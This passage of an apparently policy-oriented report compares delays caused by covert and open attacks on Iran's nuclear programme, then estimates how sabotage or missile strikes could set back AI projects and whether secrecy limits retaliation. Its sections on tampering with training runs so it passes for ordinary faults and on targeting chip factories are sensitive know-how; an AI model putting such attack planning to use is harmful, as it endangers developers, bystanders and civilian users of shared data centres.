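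Five months later Iran had repaired very little. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, saw no repairs at Natanz in satellite images. Staff there had scattered at least 19 cooling units around the site, presumably to protect them from another attack. Soil still blocked the tunnels into Fordow. They judged that Iran could not enrich uranium or make centrifuges in any significant quantity.

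A centrifuge-parts factory at Karaj was attacked both covertly and openly, which allows a rough comparison. A drone damaged it in June 2021, in what Albright and colleagues describe as an Israeli campaign of disruption. Iran moved some of the work to Isfahan, repaired the Karaj factory and resumed making parts there. The bombing of June 2025 did far more damage. It left the factory in ruins, with the debris still uncleared in November, and it also hit Isfahan.

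Construction meanwhile continued at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that nobody had bombed. Iran had announced in 2020 that it would assemble centrifuges there, and the halls may be large enough for an enrichment plant. Iran could respond to the bombing by moving more of its programme into similar tunnels.

### What the rival estimates measured

President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Other officials estimated that they had set it back by anywhere from months to many years. Kelsey Davenport collected the early estimates in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025). The last row of the table comes from a May 2026 Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

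| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked assessment | "maybe a few months" | The setback to the programme as a whole |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, 25 June 2025 | "many years" | The setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | "years" | The time needed to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
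| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, 29 June 2025 | a "matter of months" | The time before Iran could enrich some uranium again |
| Pentagon, 2 July 2025 | "one to two years" | The setback to the programme as a whole |
| US intelligence agencies, after the strikes | nine months to a year, up from three to six months | The time needed to build one bomb, if Iran tried |

Several of these estimates are compatible, since Iran could get a few centrifuges spinning within months and still need years to rebuild three industrial sites. Grossi himself told French radio in autumn 2025 that the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran*.

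The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon, however, did disagree. The agency wrote its leaked assessment soon after the strikes and with "low confidence". Officials who described it to CNN said that the centrifuges were largely intact, which later evidence contradicts, and that the enriched uranium had survived, which still seems likely. The Pentagon and the Israeli government were each judging their own operations. Israel's estimate of "many years" assumes that Iran would have to replace most of what it lost before it could build a bomb.

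The intelligence agencies' figures are the most useful because they cover how long Iran would need to build a bomb both before and after the strikes. But that time is counted from when Iran decides to build one, so the change in it is not yet a delay in the sense of *T′* − *T*. If Iran had started in mid-June 2025, it would have had a bomb between September and December 2025 without the strikes and between March and June 2026 with them, a delay of three to nine months.

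Iran did not start building a bomb, though, and it did not rebuild its main plants. In May 2026 Reuters' sources said that the agencies still estimated Iran would need nine months to a year to build one. That put the earliest date for a bomb between February and May 2027, roughly 14 to 20 months later than it would have been without the strikes. This delay is close to the Pentagon's estimate. Part of it comes from Iran's decision not to rebuild, which may be partly due to fear of being bombed again.

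Both calculations assume that Iran would otherwise have raced to build a bomb in June 2025. Davenport notes that neither attacker presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build one, and Grossi said the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. If Iran meant to stay just short of a bomb, the strikes lengthened the warning other states would get but did not delay an actual weapon.

### The campaign that began in February 2026

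President Trump announced the second campaign in a video on 28 February 2026. He wanted to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but also to destroy its missiles and navy, weaken its allied militias and encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that the 2025 attacks had left few valuable nuclear targets.

The attackers therefore turned to weaponisation, the work of turning enriched uranium into an explosive device. The Jerusalem Post reported that Albright's Institute had identified the sites from satellite images. They included two universities in Tehran and Min Zadai, a partly underground complex where, according to the Israeli military, scientists were developing weapon components. The attackers also hit Taleghan 2, a site for testing explosives inside the Parchin military complex. An attack had already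 destroyed it in the autumn of 2024, and Iran had nearly finished rebuilding it a year later. Some parts of a weapons programme are evidently much quicker to replace than an enrichment plant.

Israel also hit a uranium-processing facility in late March. The European Council on Foreign Relations lists Iran's only uranium ore mill, at Ardakan, among the plants destroyed. A truce on 7 April ended most of the fighting, but attacks may have continued. In July, Iran's atomic energy organisation accused the United States of striking the construction site of a nuclear power station, according to *Iran condemns US attack on Darkhoveyn nuclear power plant construction site* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

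Analysts disagree about how much the new damage delayed an Iranian bomb. After two months of war, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build one. Albright's Institute thought that the loss of the weaponisation sites had probably lengthened that time significantly. Albright told Iran International that Iran would now need at least a year even to try, with much less certainty of success.

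The disagreement may arise partly because some of the work can go on in parallel. If Iran needs nine months to produce weapons-grade uranium and six to prepare the rest of the bomb, adding two months to the second task doesn't change the finishing date. The loss of skilled people is also hard to express in months. CSIS stresses that operating centrifuges or converting uranium takes practical experience that manuals can't provide. An Iranian team without that experience might finish on time but build a device that fails. The European Council on Foreign Relations says Iran has probably trained many more scientists than Israel has killed.

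Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst who once led American assessments of Iran's nuclear programme, gave Reuters a simpler explanation: the United States had not made nuclear targets a priority, and as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach.

### The missing uranium

When Israel attacked in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. About 265 kilograms of this was uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten.

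Iran would still have to enrich its 60 per cent uranium further for an efficient weapon, but most of the enrichment work is done. Natural uranium contains about 140 kilograms of heavier uranium for each kilogram of uranium-235. Enrichment to 60 per cent cuts that to two-thirds of a kilogram, and enrichment to the 90 per cent usual for weapons cuts it to about a tenth. A small hidden plant could therefore finish a job that once needed the huge halls at Natanz, so the length of the delay depends more on whether the uranium survived than on how many centrifuges were lost.

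Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the uranium is. The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026) reports that Grossi said in March 2026 that a little over 200 kilograms had been in tunnels at Isfahan at the last inspection and was probably still there. He believed that Natanz also held some and that the strikes might have destroyed part of the rest. Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026) reports that by the end of April he said most of the highly enriched uranium was probably at Isfahan. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, reportedly told senators in 2025 that the United States could not destroy the deepest parts of the Isfahan site, which may be why it used cruise missiles there and hit the entrances. The European Council on Foreign Relations calls the stockpile "largely intact but trapped".

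On 13 November 2026, the IAEA reported that it still could not verify the location or condition of any of the 440.9 kilograms, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The same was true of about 8,600 kilograms of uranium enriched to lower levels.

### How the attackers lost sight of the programme

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. On 12 June, Iran told them about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. They planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel's bombing began that day and prevented the visit (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*). No inspector has ever seen the plant, and the IAEA is not sure exactly where it is.

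Iran's parliament then passed a law against cooperating with the agency until Iran received assurances that its sites and scientists would be safe. Inspectors did return to some undamaged sites in 2025. After the second campaign began, access shrank further, and by November 2026 the only recent visit was to the Bushehr power station in September, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

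Inspectors rely on an unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage to show that no nuclear material has gone missing. Grossi wrote in November that the IAEA had lost this "continuity of knowledge" about highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. To restore it, inspectors would have to regain access and also establish what had happened while they were away.

An open attack leaves the attacker knowing less about the target's program, partly because the target can see the attack coming. Iran had threatened to move its uranium if anyone attacked, and the IAEA tracked a convoy that apparently took a substantial amount away from Fordow shortly before the war. The target also has reason to distrust inspectors afterwards. An accurate report on the damage would show the attackers what to bomb next, and Iran complains that both campaigns followed critical findings by the IAEA.

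According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, American agencies watch Isfahan and have high confidence that they would notice an attempt to recover the uranium. Satellites can show vehicles at a tunnel entrance but not what is in a container, and watching Isfahan helps only if the uranium is there.

Poor information can also affect the decision to attack again. Trump justified the 2026 campaign partly by saying that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. CSIS found that Iran had made no significant effort to restore its main sites. Both could be true if Iran was rebuilding elsewhere, which inspectors might have been able to determine.

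Stuxnet did not have this drawback at first, because inspectors stayed at Natanz and kept counting centrifuges. But covert attacks can also push a programme out of inspectors' view, as when Iran moved the work from Karaj to an undisclosed part of Isfahan.

Iraq shows that inspectors can lose track of a programme even when they keep their access. After 1981 they continued to visit Iraq's declared sites while Iraqi scientists built the new enrichment programme elsewhere. American planners had only two nuclear targets on their list when the Gulf War bombing began in January 1991, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Inspectors later found more than twenty sites.

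### The wider record

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann looked beyond Osirak to other wartime and peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities, from the Allied raids on the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water to Israel's 2007 strike on Syria. They found that some attacks delayed the target's programme and others made little difference.

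The sample is small, and many of the attacks took place during wars already under way. Germany in 1945 and Iraq in 1991 also lost those wars, so it is hard to separate the effect of bombing a nuclear site from the effect of defeat. A companion study covering 1941 to 2000 found that states were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they had already fought the target, when its government was highly autocratic and when the two states' foreign policies diverged. Such targets may be unusually determined to rebuild, in which case the historical record could understate what an attack would achieve against a less committed government.

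The table sets the three open attacks beside Stuxnet. The figures for Iran in 2025 are calculated from the American intelligence estimates.

| Attack | Delay to a bomb | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Published estimates run from none to five years or more. Inspection data fit some months best. | How many centrifuges Iran would otherwise have run, and whether it was trying to build a bomb |
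| Osirak, 1981 | Perhaps several years, perhaps none. The raid may even have brought a bomb closer. | Whether Iraq would have used the reactor for weapons |
| Iran, June 2025 | Three to nine months at first, and 14 to 20 months by May 2026, if Iran would otherwise have started a bomb in June 2025 | Whether Iran would have started one, and whether it can recover its uranium |
| Iran, from February 2026 | No measurable addition by May 2026, according to US intelligence. Albright's Institute thinks the addition was probably significant. | How much the loss of scientists and weapons laboratories matters, with no inspectors to check |

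## What sabotage or a strike could do to an AI project

Past attacks on nuclear enrichment plants offer clues about attacks on AI projects, because both depend on scarce equipment in large buildings. The comparison is imperfect because an AI project, unlike an enrichment plant, can copy most of what it produces. There is also no public case of a state attacking an AI project to stop it, so estimates of how long an attack would delay one rest on arithmetic and modelling. The closest real events are Iran's 2026 attacks on commercial data centres in the Gulf.

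### How the target differs from an enrichment plant

| | Enrichment plant | Frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Centrifuges, which Iran had to make for itself | Chips, which come from very few factories but in larger numbers every year |
| Product | Enriched uranium, which can be in only one place at a time | Weights and code, which the developer can copy |
| Know-how | Engineers with years of practice on one type of machine | Researchers whose methods work on any suitable chips |
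| Sites | A few | Many data centres, some of which could take over work from others |
| Owner | The state | Usually private companies |
| Other users | Almost none | Banks, businesses and public agencies that rent computers in the same buildings |

How far an attack sets a project back depends most on whether its work has been copied. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says that if states enforced an AI agreement by destroying a violator's compute, the violator might copy out its weights and research insights just before losing its data centres, and so begin the race to rebuild with a decisive head start. As with Iran's surviving uranium, most of the work of making the weights would already be done, but the weights would be far easier to hide. Copies might also survive abroad. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

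Even if a developer kept its model's weights, losing its data centres would set it back, because it needs chips to run the model at scale and to train the next one.

Developers would also keep their know-how after losing a data centre. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that AI improves partly through better algorithms and chips, neither of which depends on a large cluster in a particular place. As these gains accumulate and training becomes easier to spread over many sites, developers may eventually be able to pass today's frontier without any giant data centre. The paper concludes that attacks could slow AI but would probably not halt it permanently. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also questions whether sabotage could deny a rival its progress.

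Private ownership could lengthen the delay if investors and insurers refuse to pay for a new data centre next to the ruins of the old one, or shorten it if the government steps in and pays. Civilian use means that an attack harms more bystanders, but also that the country has a large reserve of computers it could take over in an emergency.

### Sabotage that looks like bad luck

Short of bombing, a saboteur has five broad routes into an AI project: its data, its computation, its hardware supply, its power and cooling, and its staff. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers much the same list from the defender's side, with separate discussions of energy, personnel, cybersecurity, and the hardware and software supply chains. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) adds another route. A hostile state could use information operations to stir up existing local resentment of data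 centres and the electricity and water projects they need, which would delay construction without a break-in or any damage.

Some of these attacks, such as a power cut, would be obvious. Tampering with data or calculations could pass for an ordinary fault, because training often goes wrong anyway. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. Most of the interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A few more would not have stood out, just as a few extra broken centrifuges did not stand out at Natanz.

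Frequent failures have also made developers good at recovering, which limits what a saboteur can achieve. During training they regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and after a crash they restart from the latest one. Despite its interruptions, Meta's run spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

An attack on a single run delays the developers by roughly the time since the last sound checkpoint, plus the time needed to find the fault. A crash might therefore set them back by hours. If tampering began in the second week of a run and the developers found it in the tenth, they would lose eight weeks plus however long the investigation took. If they could not tell when it began, they might start again from scratch, losing around three months on a three-month run. To cause a much longer delay, the saboteur would have to keep its access and spoil the next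 run too.

Testing during training further limits what a saboteur can do undetected, because developers can compare a model's abilities with what they expected from smaller runs. The saboteur therefore faces the same trade-off as Stuxnet's designers between doing more damage and staying hidden. Backups help only if they predate the tampering and the intruder cannot reach them, so a patient saboteur with good access could still do serious harm.

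### How quickly new chips replace destroyed ones

How long a physical strike delays an AI project depends mostly on what happens to the supply of new chips. Suppose a country's compute doubles every *d* months, and its AI project will succeed once the country has *R* times today's amount. A rival then destroys a fraction *f* of today's compute.

If the planned additions still arrive on schedule, the country will always have what it would have had anyway, minus the part it lost. After *t* months that comes to 2^(*t*/*d*) − *f*, measured in units of today's compute. Setting this equal to *R*, and subtracting the time the project would have needed without the attack, gives a delay of

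*d* × log₂((*R* + *f*)/*R*).

If *d* = 12 months and *R* = 4, the project would succeed in two years without an attack. Losing nine-tenths of the country's compute (*f* = 0.9) would delay it by only about 3.5 months, because the chips due over those two years amount to three times today's stock.

The result is very different if growth depends on what survives, for instance because working data centres earn the money for new ones. Compute after *t* months is then (1 − *f*) × 2^(*t*/*d*), and the delay is

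*d* × log₂(1/(1 − *f*)),

or about 40 months with the same numbers. This second formula also applies to an attacker that keeps coming back and destroys nine-tenths of all new compute as it arrives.

| Share of compute destroyed | Delay if planned additions continue | Delay if growth depends on what survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 3.5 months | 40 months |
| 99% | 3.8 months | 80 months |

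In the middle column, greater destruction adds almost no delay, but better timing has a larger effect. If the project is about to succeed when the attack comes, so that *R* is close to 1, losing 90 per cent of the compute delays the project by about 11 months even if every planned chip arrives.

These numbers are only illustrations, calculated without improvements in software and as if the project could use all of a country's compute. A real country would probably fall between the two cases, depending on how willing its government and investors were to keep building.

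### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A quantitative model published in 2026 replaces these round numbers with forecasts for the United States and China. It starts from a goal, such as the compute needed to train a superintelligence or an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. The goal is measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If a new algorithm halves the calculations needed for a given result, effective compute doubles.

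The author then combines three inputs:

- Romeo Dean's forecast of how fast the world's AI compute will grow.
- Data from the research group Epoch AI on how that compute is divided among countries and sites. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world total and falls to 9 per cent by the date of the strike, because the author expects the United States to close off some of its access to foreign chips.
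- A model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. More compute leads to faster discovery of better algorithms, so destroying chips also slows research.

Finally, the author removes some of the compute and calculates how much later each country reaches the goal. The strikes come in three sizes, and the smallest has two versions.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the project |
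|---|---|---|
| Minimal, against data centres | 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute | Very little delay, because new chips soon make up the loss |
| Minimal, against the supply chain | Leading factories that make and package AI chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, if the strike comes early |
| Medium | Both of the above | Not much more delay at its peak, but strikes remain useful until later |
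| Maximal | Existing compute and chip factories, then 90 per cent of new compute every month | Much longer delay than in the other scenarios |

Overall, the author estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. No scenario with a strike in the last year before superintelligence produced a delay of more than three years.

Attacks on chip factories are so effective because most of the chips that will matter have not been made yet, and very few plants can make them. But the attacks work best early, when a government has the least evidence that a rival's project is dangerous. By the time powerful systems provide that evidence, the rival may already have installed the chips it needs.

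Even a conservative target list includes several dozen sites, among them data centres on the rival's mainland and factories in the supply chain. The attacker might have to hit several buildings or power connections at each one. By comparison, Israel destroyed Osirak in a single raid, and the American operation of June 2025 hit three sites. The author thinks the United States would find a strike on this scale extremely difficult against another nuclear power, and that China could hardly carry one out. China would have more targets and less ability to reach them, and it would be destroying factories that supply many of its own chips.

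The defending government can also pool the compute that survives a strike. In the model, this means giving nine-tenths of the country's surviving and future compute to its leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research and development. Pooling nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike, and after a smaller one the leading project can have more compute than before the attack. For example, if the company had 25 per cent of the country's compute and the strike destroyed 60 per cent of the total, the company would end up with nine-tenths of the remaining 40 per cent, which is 36 per cent of the original total.

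Several assumptions probably make the delay look too short. In the model, the defender sticks to its original building plans whatever the cost, although the author admits that investors and insurers would be reluctant to fund new targets. Algorithms also improve very quickly in the model, because AI systems do more and more of the research. If that feedback is weaker than the author expects, chips will matter more and losing them will cause a longer delay. The model covers only compute, so it leaves out the loss of staff and sabotage of the software.

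Other assumptions favour the attacker. The scenarios start from an assumed share of compute destroyed, so they don't account for how air defences, missed targets and retaliation could reduce the damage. The data on where China keeps its compute are also thin.

The range of one to five years is best treated as a rough guess, since it could be too low or too high. The finding that chip factories matter more than existing data centres is more reliable, because it follows from rapid growth in compute and doesn't depend on the exact forecast. Because of the same growth, a single strike on data centres would achieve too little to be worthwhile unless it also deterred the defender from rebuilding.

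### What happened to the data centres in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres show how such buildings hold up when attacked, though the attacks were not meant to stop an AI project. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* dates the first strikes to 1 March 2026. The Intercept's account implies 3 March, but Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) was already describing the damage early that morning.

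Drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, and another struck close to an AWS site in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to keep working if another group fails. The first strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Some banking operations suffered, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel.

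Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported a second disruption in Bahrain later in March, though AWS would not confirm direct damage. A second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. It was still down in July, when the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

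The Guards acknowledged the attacks. They said they chose the Bahrain site because of Amazon's ties to American military operations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE*. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* reports that one claim of responsibility came days after Iran warned that it might target American companies in the Gulf.

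On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company promising its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had moved their work to other regions before the Bahrain region failed in April, so most of the work was interrupted for much less time than the buildings were out of use.

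A frontier training run would be harder to move than a bank's records, because it needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together, and few places have that many to spare. A developer that keeps very few copies of its weights to make theft harder also runs a greater risk of losing them all in a strike.

The attacks have already affected plans for AI infrastructure. The Emirates had intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. Reuters' sources now expect a network of data centres across the country instead, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The authorities are also considering air defences and putting some buildings underground. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says that work is going as planned. If the sources are right, AI Frontiers' argument that developers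 cannot easily put such hardware underground may not hold for a rich government that has just had a data centre burn on its territory.

### Why better security could leave only open force

A developer that expects sabotage will try to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security at large, perhaps state-backed AI projects to rise sharply. Such projects could use their own AI systems to find and repair software flaws, and better surveillance to watch staff and buildings. If these defences worked, hackers and insiders could no longer do enough damage. This would remove the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, and a rival that still wanted to stop the project would have only missiles left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the result "a dangerously unstable situation", in which a state might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed the most advanced system was inside.

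This could happen even if security improved only partly. A state with weaker hackers would run out of covert options before a stronger one did. Even the strongest might break in but do too little harm to matter. The two authors note that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces.

Covert attacks would lead AI companies to tighten their security sooner. According to the strike model, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are mostly one-shot weapons, because each one reveals a flaw that the victim can then repair. After a few serious incidents, companies might disconnect their most sensitive computers from outside networks, divide up their research teams and screen their employees properly. A state that sabotaged a rival early, when the stakes were still low, could have no covert option left when it most needed one.

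Hardening may not get that far, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace. Natanz had no internet connection, but Stuxnet still got in, probably through contractors. An AI developer also depends on outside suppliers and on staff who need access to the system to improve it. Precautions against sabotage could also delay a project that nobody has attacked, because researchers who cannot share results freely or use outside services will probably work more slowly.

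Protection against bombs could take longer to build than protection against hackers. A company can repair software in days and tighten its hiring rules in months, but it needs years to move a gigawatt of computers underground or spread them across a country. During those years, an open strike could be more effective than covert sabotage, if only because the covert methods had stopped working.

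## Whether secrecy keeps retaliation small

Much of the case for covert sabotage is that a hidden attack is less likely than an open one to start a war. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson gives the fullest explanation of why that might be true. The book examines why states fight each other in secret and why their enemies often help them hide it.

Carson's most striking example is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones from late 1950 until 1953. The Soviet deployment involved 40,000 to 70,000 personnel, and Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 aircraft, according to H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), in which three scholars review Carson's book and he replies. American intelligence soon noticed. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, quotes memos from 1951 and 1952 in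 which US agencies described a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union. The US government nevertheless said nothing publicly, and its records on the matter stayed classified for about half a century.

### How silence can limit a conflict

Carson argues that leaders who want to keep a conflict small face two dangers. Their own hawks may demand revenge, and their enemy may misread a limited move as the start of a bigger one. Secrecy helps with both. Applied to sabotage, the mechanism would work like this:

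1. The attacker damages the target and does not admit it.
2. The target's leaders find out, usually through their intelligence services, but their public doesn't.
3. With no public humiliation to avenge, the leaders can respond later, respond quietly or let the matter drop.
4. They also notice that the attacker took trouble to hide its role, which suggests that it doesn't want a wider conflict.
5. They keep the secret too, which tells the attacker that they want the same thing.

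Carson calls the last step collusion, though the two governments need not talk to each other. He compares it to a theatre where rivals can see each other backstage while the audience sees only the performance.

Secrecy is a believable sign of restraint because states give something up to maintain it. The Hudson Institute's book review *Secret Wars* explains that a state that intervenes covertly may have to send a smaller force with worse supplies, and that it forgoes the credit for standing by its allies. A state that detects the intervention and keeps quiet gives up a propaganda victory.

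That reasoning is weaker for sabotage. Stuxnet's designers also showed restraint, but they did so to stay hidden and strike again. A victim that uncovers such an operation has little reason to see the attacker's restraint as goodwill.

Carson tested his theory on 16 interventions in four wars, in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. According to John Schuessler, a reviewer in the H-Diplo | ISSF roundtable, it correctly explained both the outcome and the reasoning in 12 of them. That is a good record, but all 16 were interventions in wars already under way. Carson told an interviewer, in E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), that other considerations often explain secrecy in peacetime covert action and isolated raids. Peacetime sabotage of an AI project therefore falls outside what he tested, even if some of the same pressures apply.

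Schuessler raises a more serious problem for AI. He suspects that the great powers kept these wars secret because they could tolerate losing them, and he doubts that the theory would hold in a war over Taiwan, where the stakes are much higher. If governments see superintelligence as a matter of survival, as MAIM assumes, the target may consider its project vital enough to retaliate even if secrecy spares it embarrassment.

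Jessica Weeks, another reviewer, points out that secrecy can also be dangerous for elected leaders. If they conceal an attack, voters may think they are ignoring a threat, and if the story leaks, voters may feel deceived. Carson replies that a president can privately brief hawkish legislators, and that leaders who want to stay in power rarely benefit from a catastrophic war. Both replies are reasonable, but the first works only if the legislators keep quiet.

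### When few people believe the denial

Covert sabotage is hard to keep secret now that anyone can buy satellite images and investigators outside government can identify foreign agents. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich, British scholars of intelligence, think covert action can survive exposure. In *Grey is the new black* (2018), they separate whether people can see who was responsible from whether the sponsor admits it, two questions that American officials had long treated as one. They use the term "implausible deniability" for cases where the sponsor is visible but does not admit responsibility.

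British officials had drawn a similar distinction by 1964. In an "untraceable" operation, nobody could prove Britain's role. In a "deniable" one, there might be real evidence of it, but ministers still thought it politically possible to deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. President Nasser knew enough about Britain's covert campaign against Egyptian forces in Yemen to send the people running it a Christmas card.

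A denial that nobody believes can still be useful because it lets the other government choose whether to respond. An open claim of responsibility is a public challenge, and a government that ignores it looks weak. Without such a claim, leaders can say they are still investigating, and their allies can disagree about whether there is anything to respond to. Cormac and Aldrich cite a clash in Syria in February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces. Moscow did not acknowledge them as its own, which helped both governments avoid a crisis.

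Their evidence consists of examples, so it shows that open secrets can stay contained but not how often they do. They also warn that when governments routinely deny what everyone suspects, people start to see covert action everywhere, and rumours that help the attacker at first may later raise tension and make conflict more likely.

### Israel's unclaimed bombing of a Syrian reactor

On the night of 5 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria that Israel believed was a nuclear reactor. Israel said nothing, because it feared a Syrian response that could lead to all-out war. Calcalist's *Israel Confirms 2007 Attack on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* reports that the Israelis expected President Bashar al-Assad to help cover up the raid, because he had not told the IAEA about the reactor and would not want to admit that Israel had destroyed it. According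 to a Lawfare analysis, an unacknowledged strike would let him deny that Syria had a nuclear programme and so refrain from responding militarily.

Assad responded to the 2007 strike much as Israel had expected. Syria accused Israel of invading its airspace but gave no details of the target, according to Jewish News' *Israel confirms it carried out strikes on 'Syrian nuclear reactor' site in 2007*. The Israeli military prepared for retaliation, but none came.

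The secret soon leaked. DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* recounts that American officials said publicly in 2008 that Israel had bombed a secret Syrian reactor, and that in 2011 the IAEA found it "very likely" that the building had been one. Syria still did not retaliate. Israel acknowledged the raid on 21 March 2018, when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu praised those responsible in a Government of Israel statement. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Bashar Assad’s Deafening Silence* reports that Syria stayed silent even then.

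The raid is good evidence that an attacker can use bombs and still give its victim a way to avoid retaliating. Assad needed to be able to pretend that nothing important had happened, and Israel could allow that by keeping quiet, whatever weapon it used. A cyberattack on the same reactor might have been harder for him to ignore than the bombing if Israel had announced it publicly.

Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear site is weaker evidence that silence prevented a war. Israel announced its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor the next day, and Iraq did not retaliate either. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981, and Syria in 2007 was much weaker than Israel, so each had a good reason for restraint regardless of publicity. PBS's *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (2018) says that from Israel's perspective the strike prevented further escalation, but Israel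 was judging its own decision.

Silence also worked in Syria because Assad had something to hide and controlled the local news. Few AI projects would meet both conditions. Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou would cut off its customers within minutes, and pictures of the fire would soon spread. Corrupting a training run would be closer to the Syrian case, since the developer might not want investors to know. An attack on a project that a government was secretly running in breach of a treaty would also be closer, because complaining about it would mean admitting the breach.

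### Iran's responses to hidden and open attacks

Iran has been the target of so many covert and open attacks that it seems to offer a direct comparison.

| Attack on Iran | Did the attacker claim it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | No | Cyberattacks on Saudi Aramco and American banks in 2012 and 2013, which US officials attributed to Iran |
| Explosion at Natanz, April 2021 | No official confirmation at the time | Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent |
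| Air strike on Iran's consulate in Damascus, 1 April 2024 | No | Iran openly fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel |
| Strike on an air defence site near Isfahan, 19 April 2024 | No | Iranian officials played it down and did not retaliate |
| Israel's bombing campaign, June 2025 | Yes | Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel over 12 days |
| American strikes on three nuclear sites, June 2025 | Yes | Iran fired 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, after a warning |
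| American and Israeli campaign from February 2026 | Yes | A wider war, including Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf |

The response to Stuxnet fits Carson's theory fairly well. In August 2012, malicious software wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Starting in September, floods of internet traffic repeatedly disrupted the websites of large American banks. Iran denied involvement in both. According to a leaked 2013 National Security Agency document, the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. Iran had answered covert attacks with deniable ones that killed nobody, and neither side went to war over them. But the retaliation hit companies that had nothing to do with Natanz, including one in a third country.

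Iran's nonviolent response to the Natanz explosion may have been more dangerous than a violent one. Two days after the blast, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, up from a previous maximum of 20. It was negotiating with world powers in Vienna at the time and may have wanted a stronger bargaining position anyway. By June 2025 it had built up the 440.9 kilograms that inspectors can no longer find. The sabotage therefore looks much riskier if escalation includes a faster nuclear programme as well as military retaliation.

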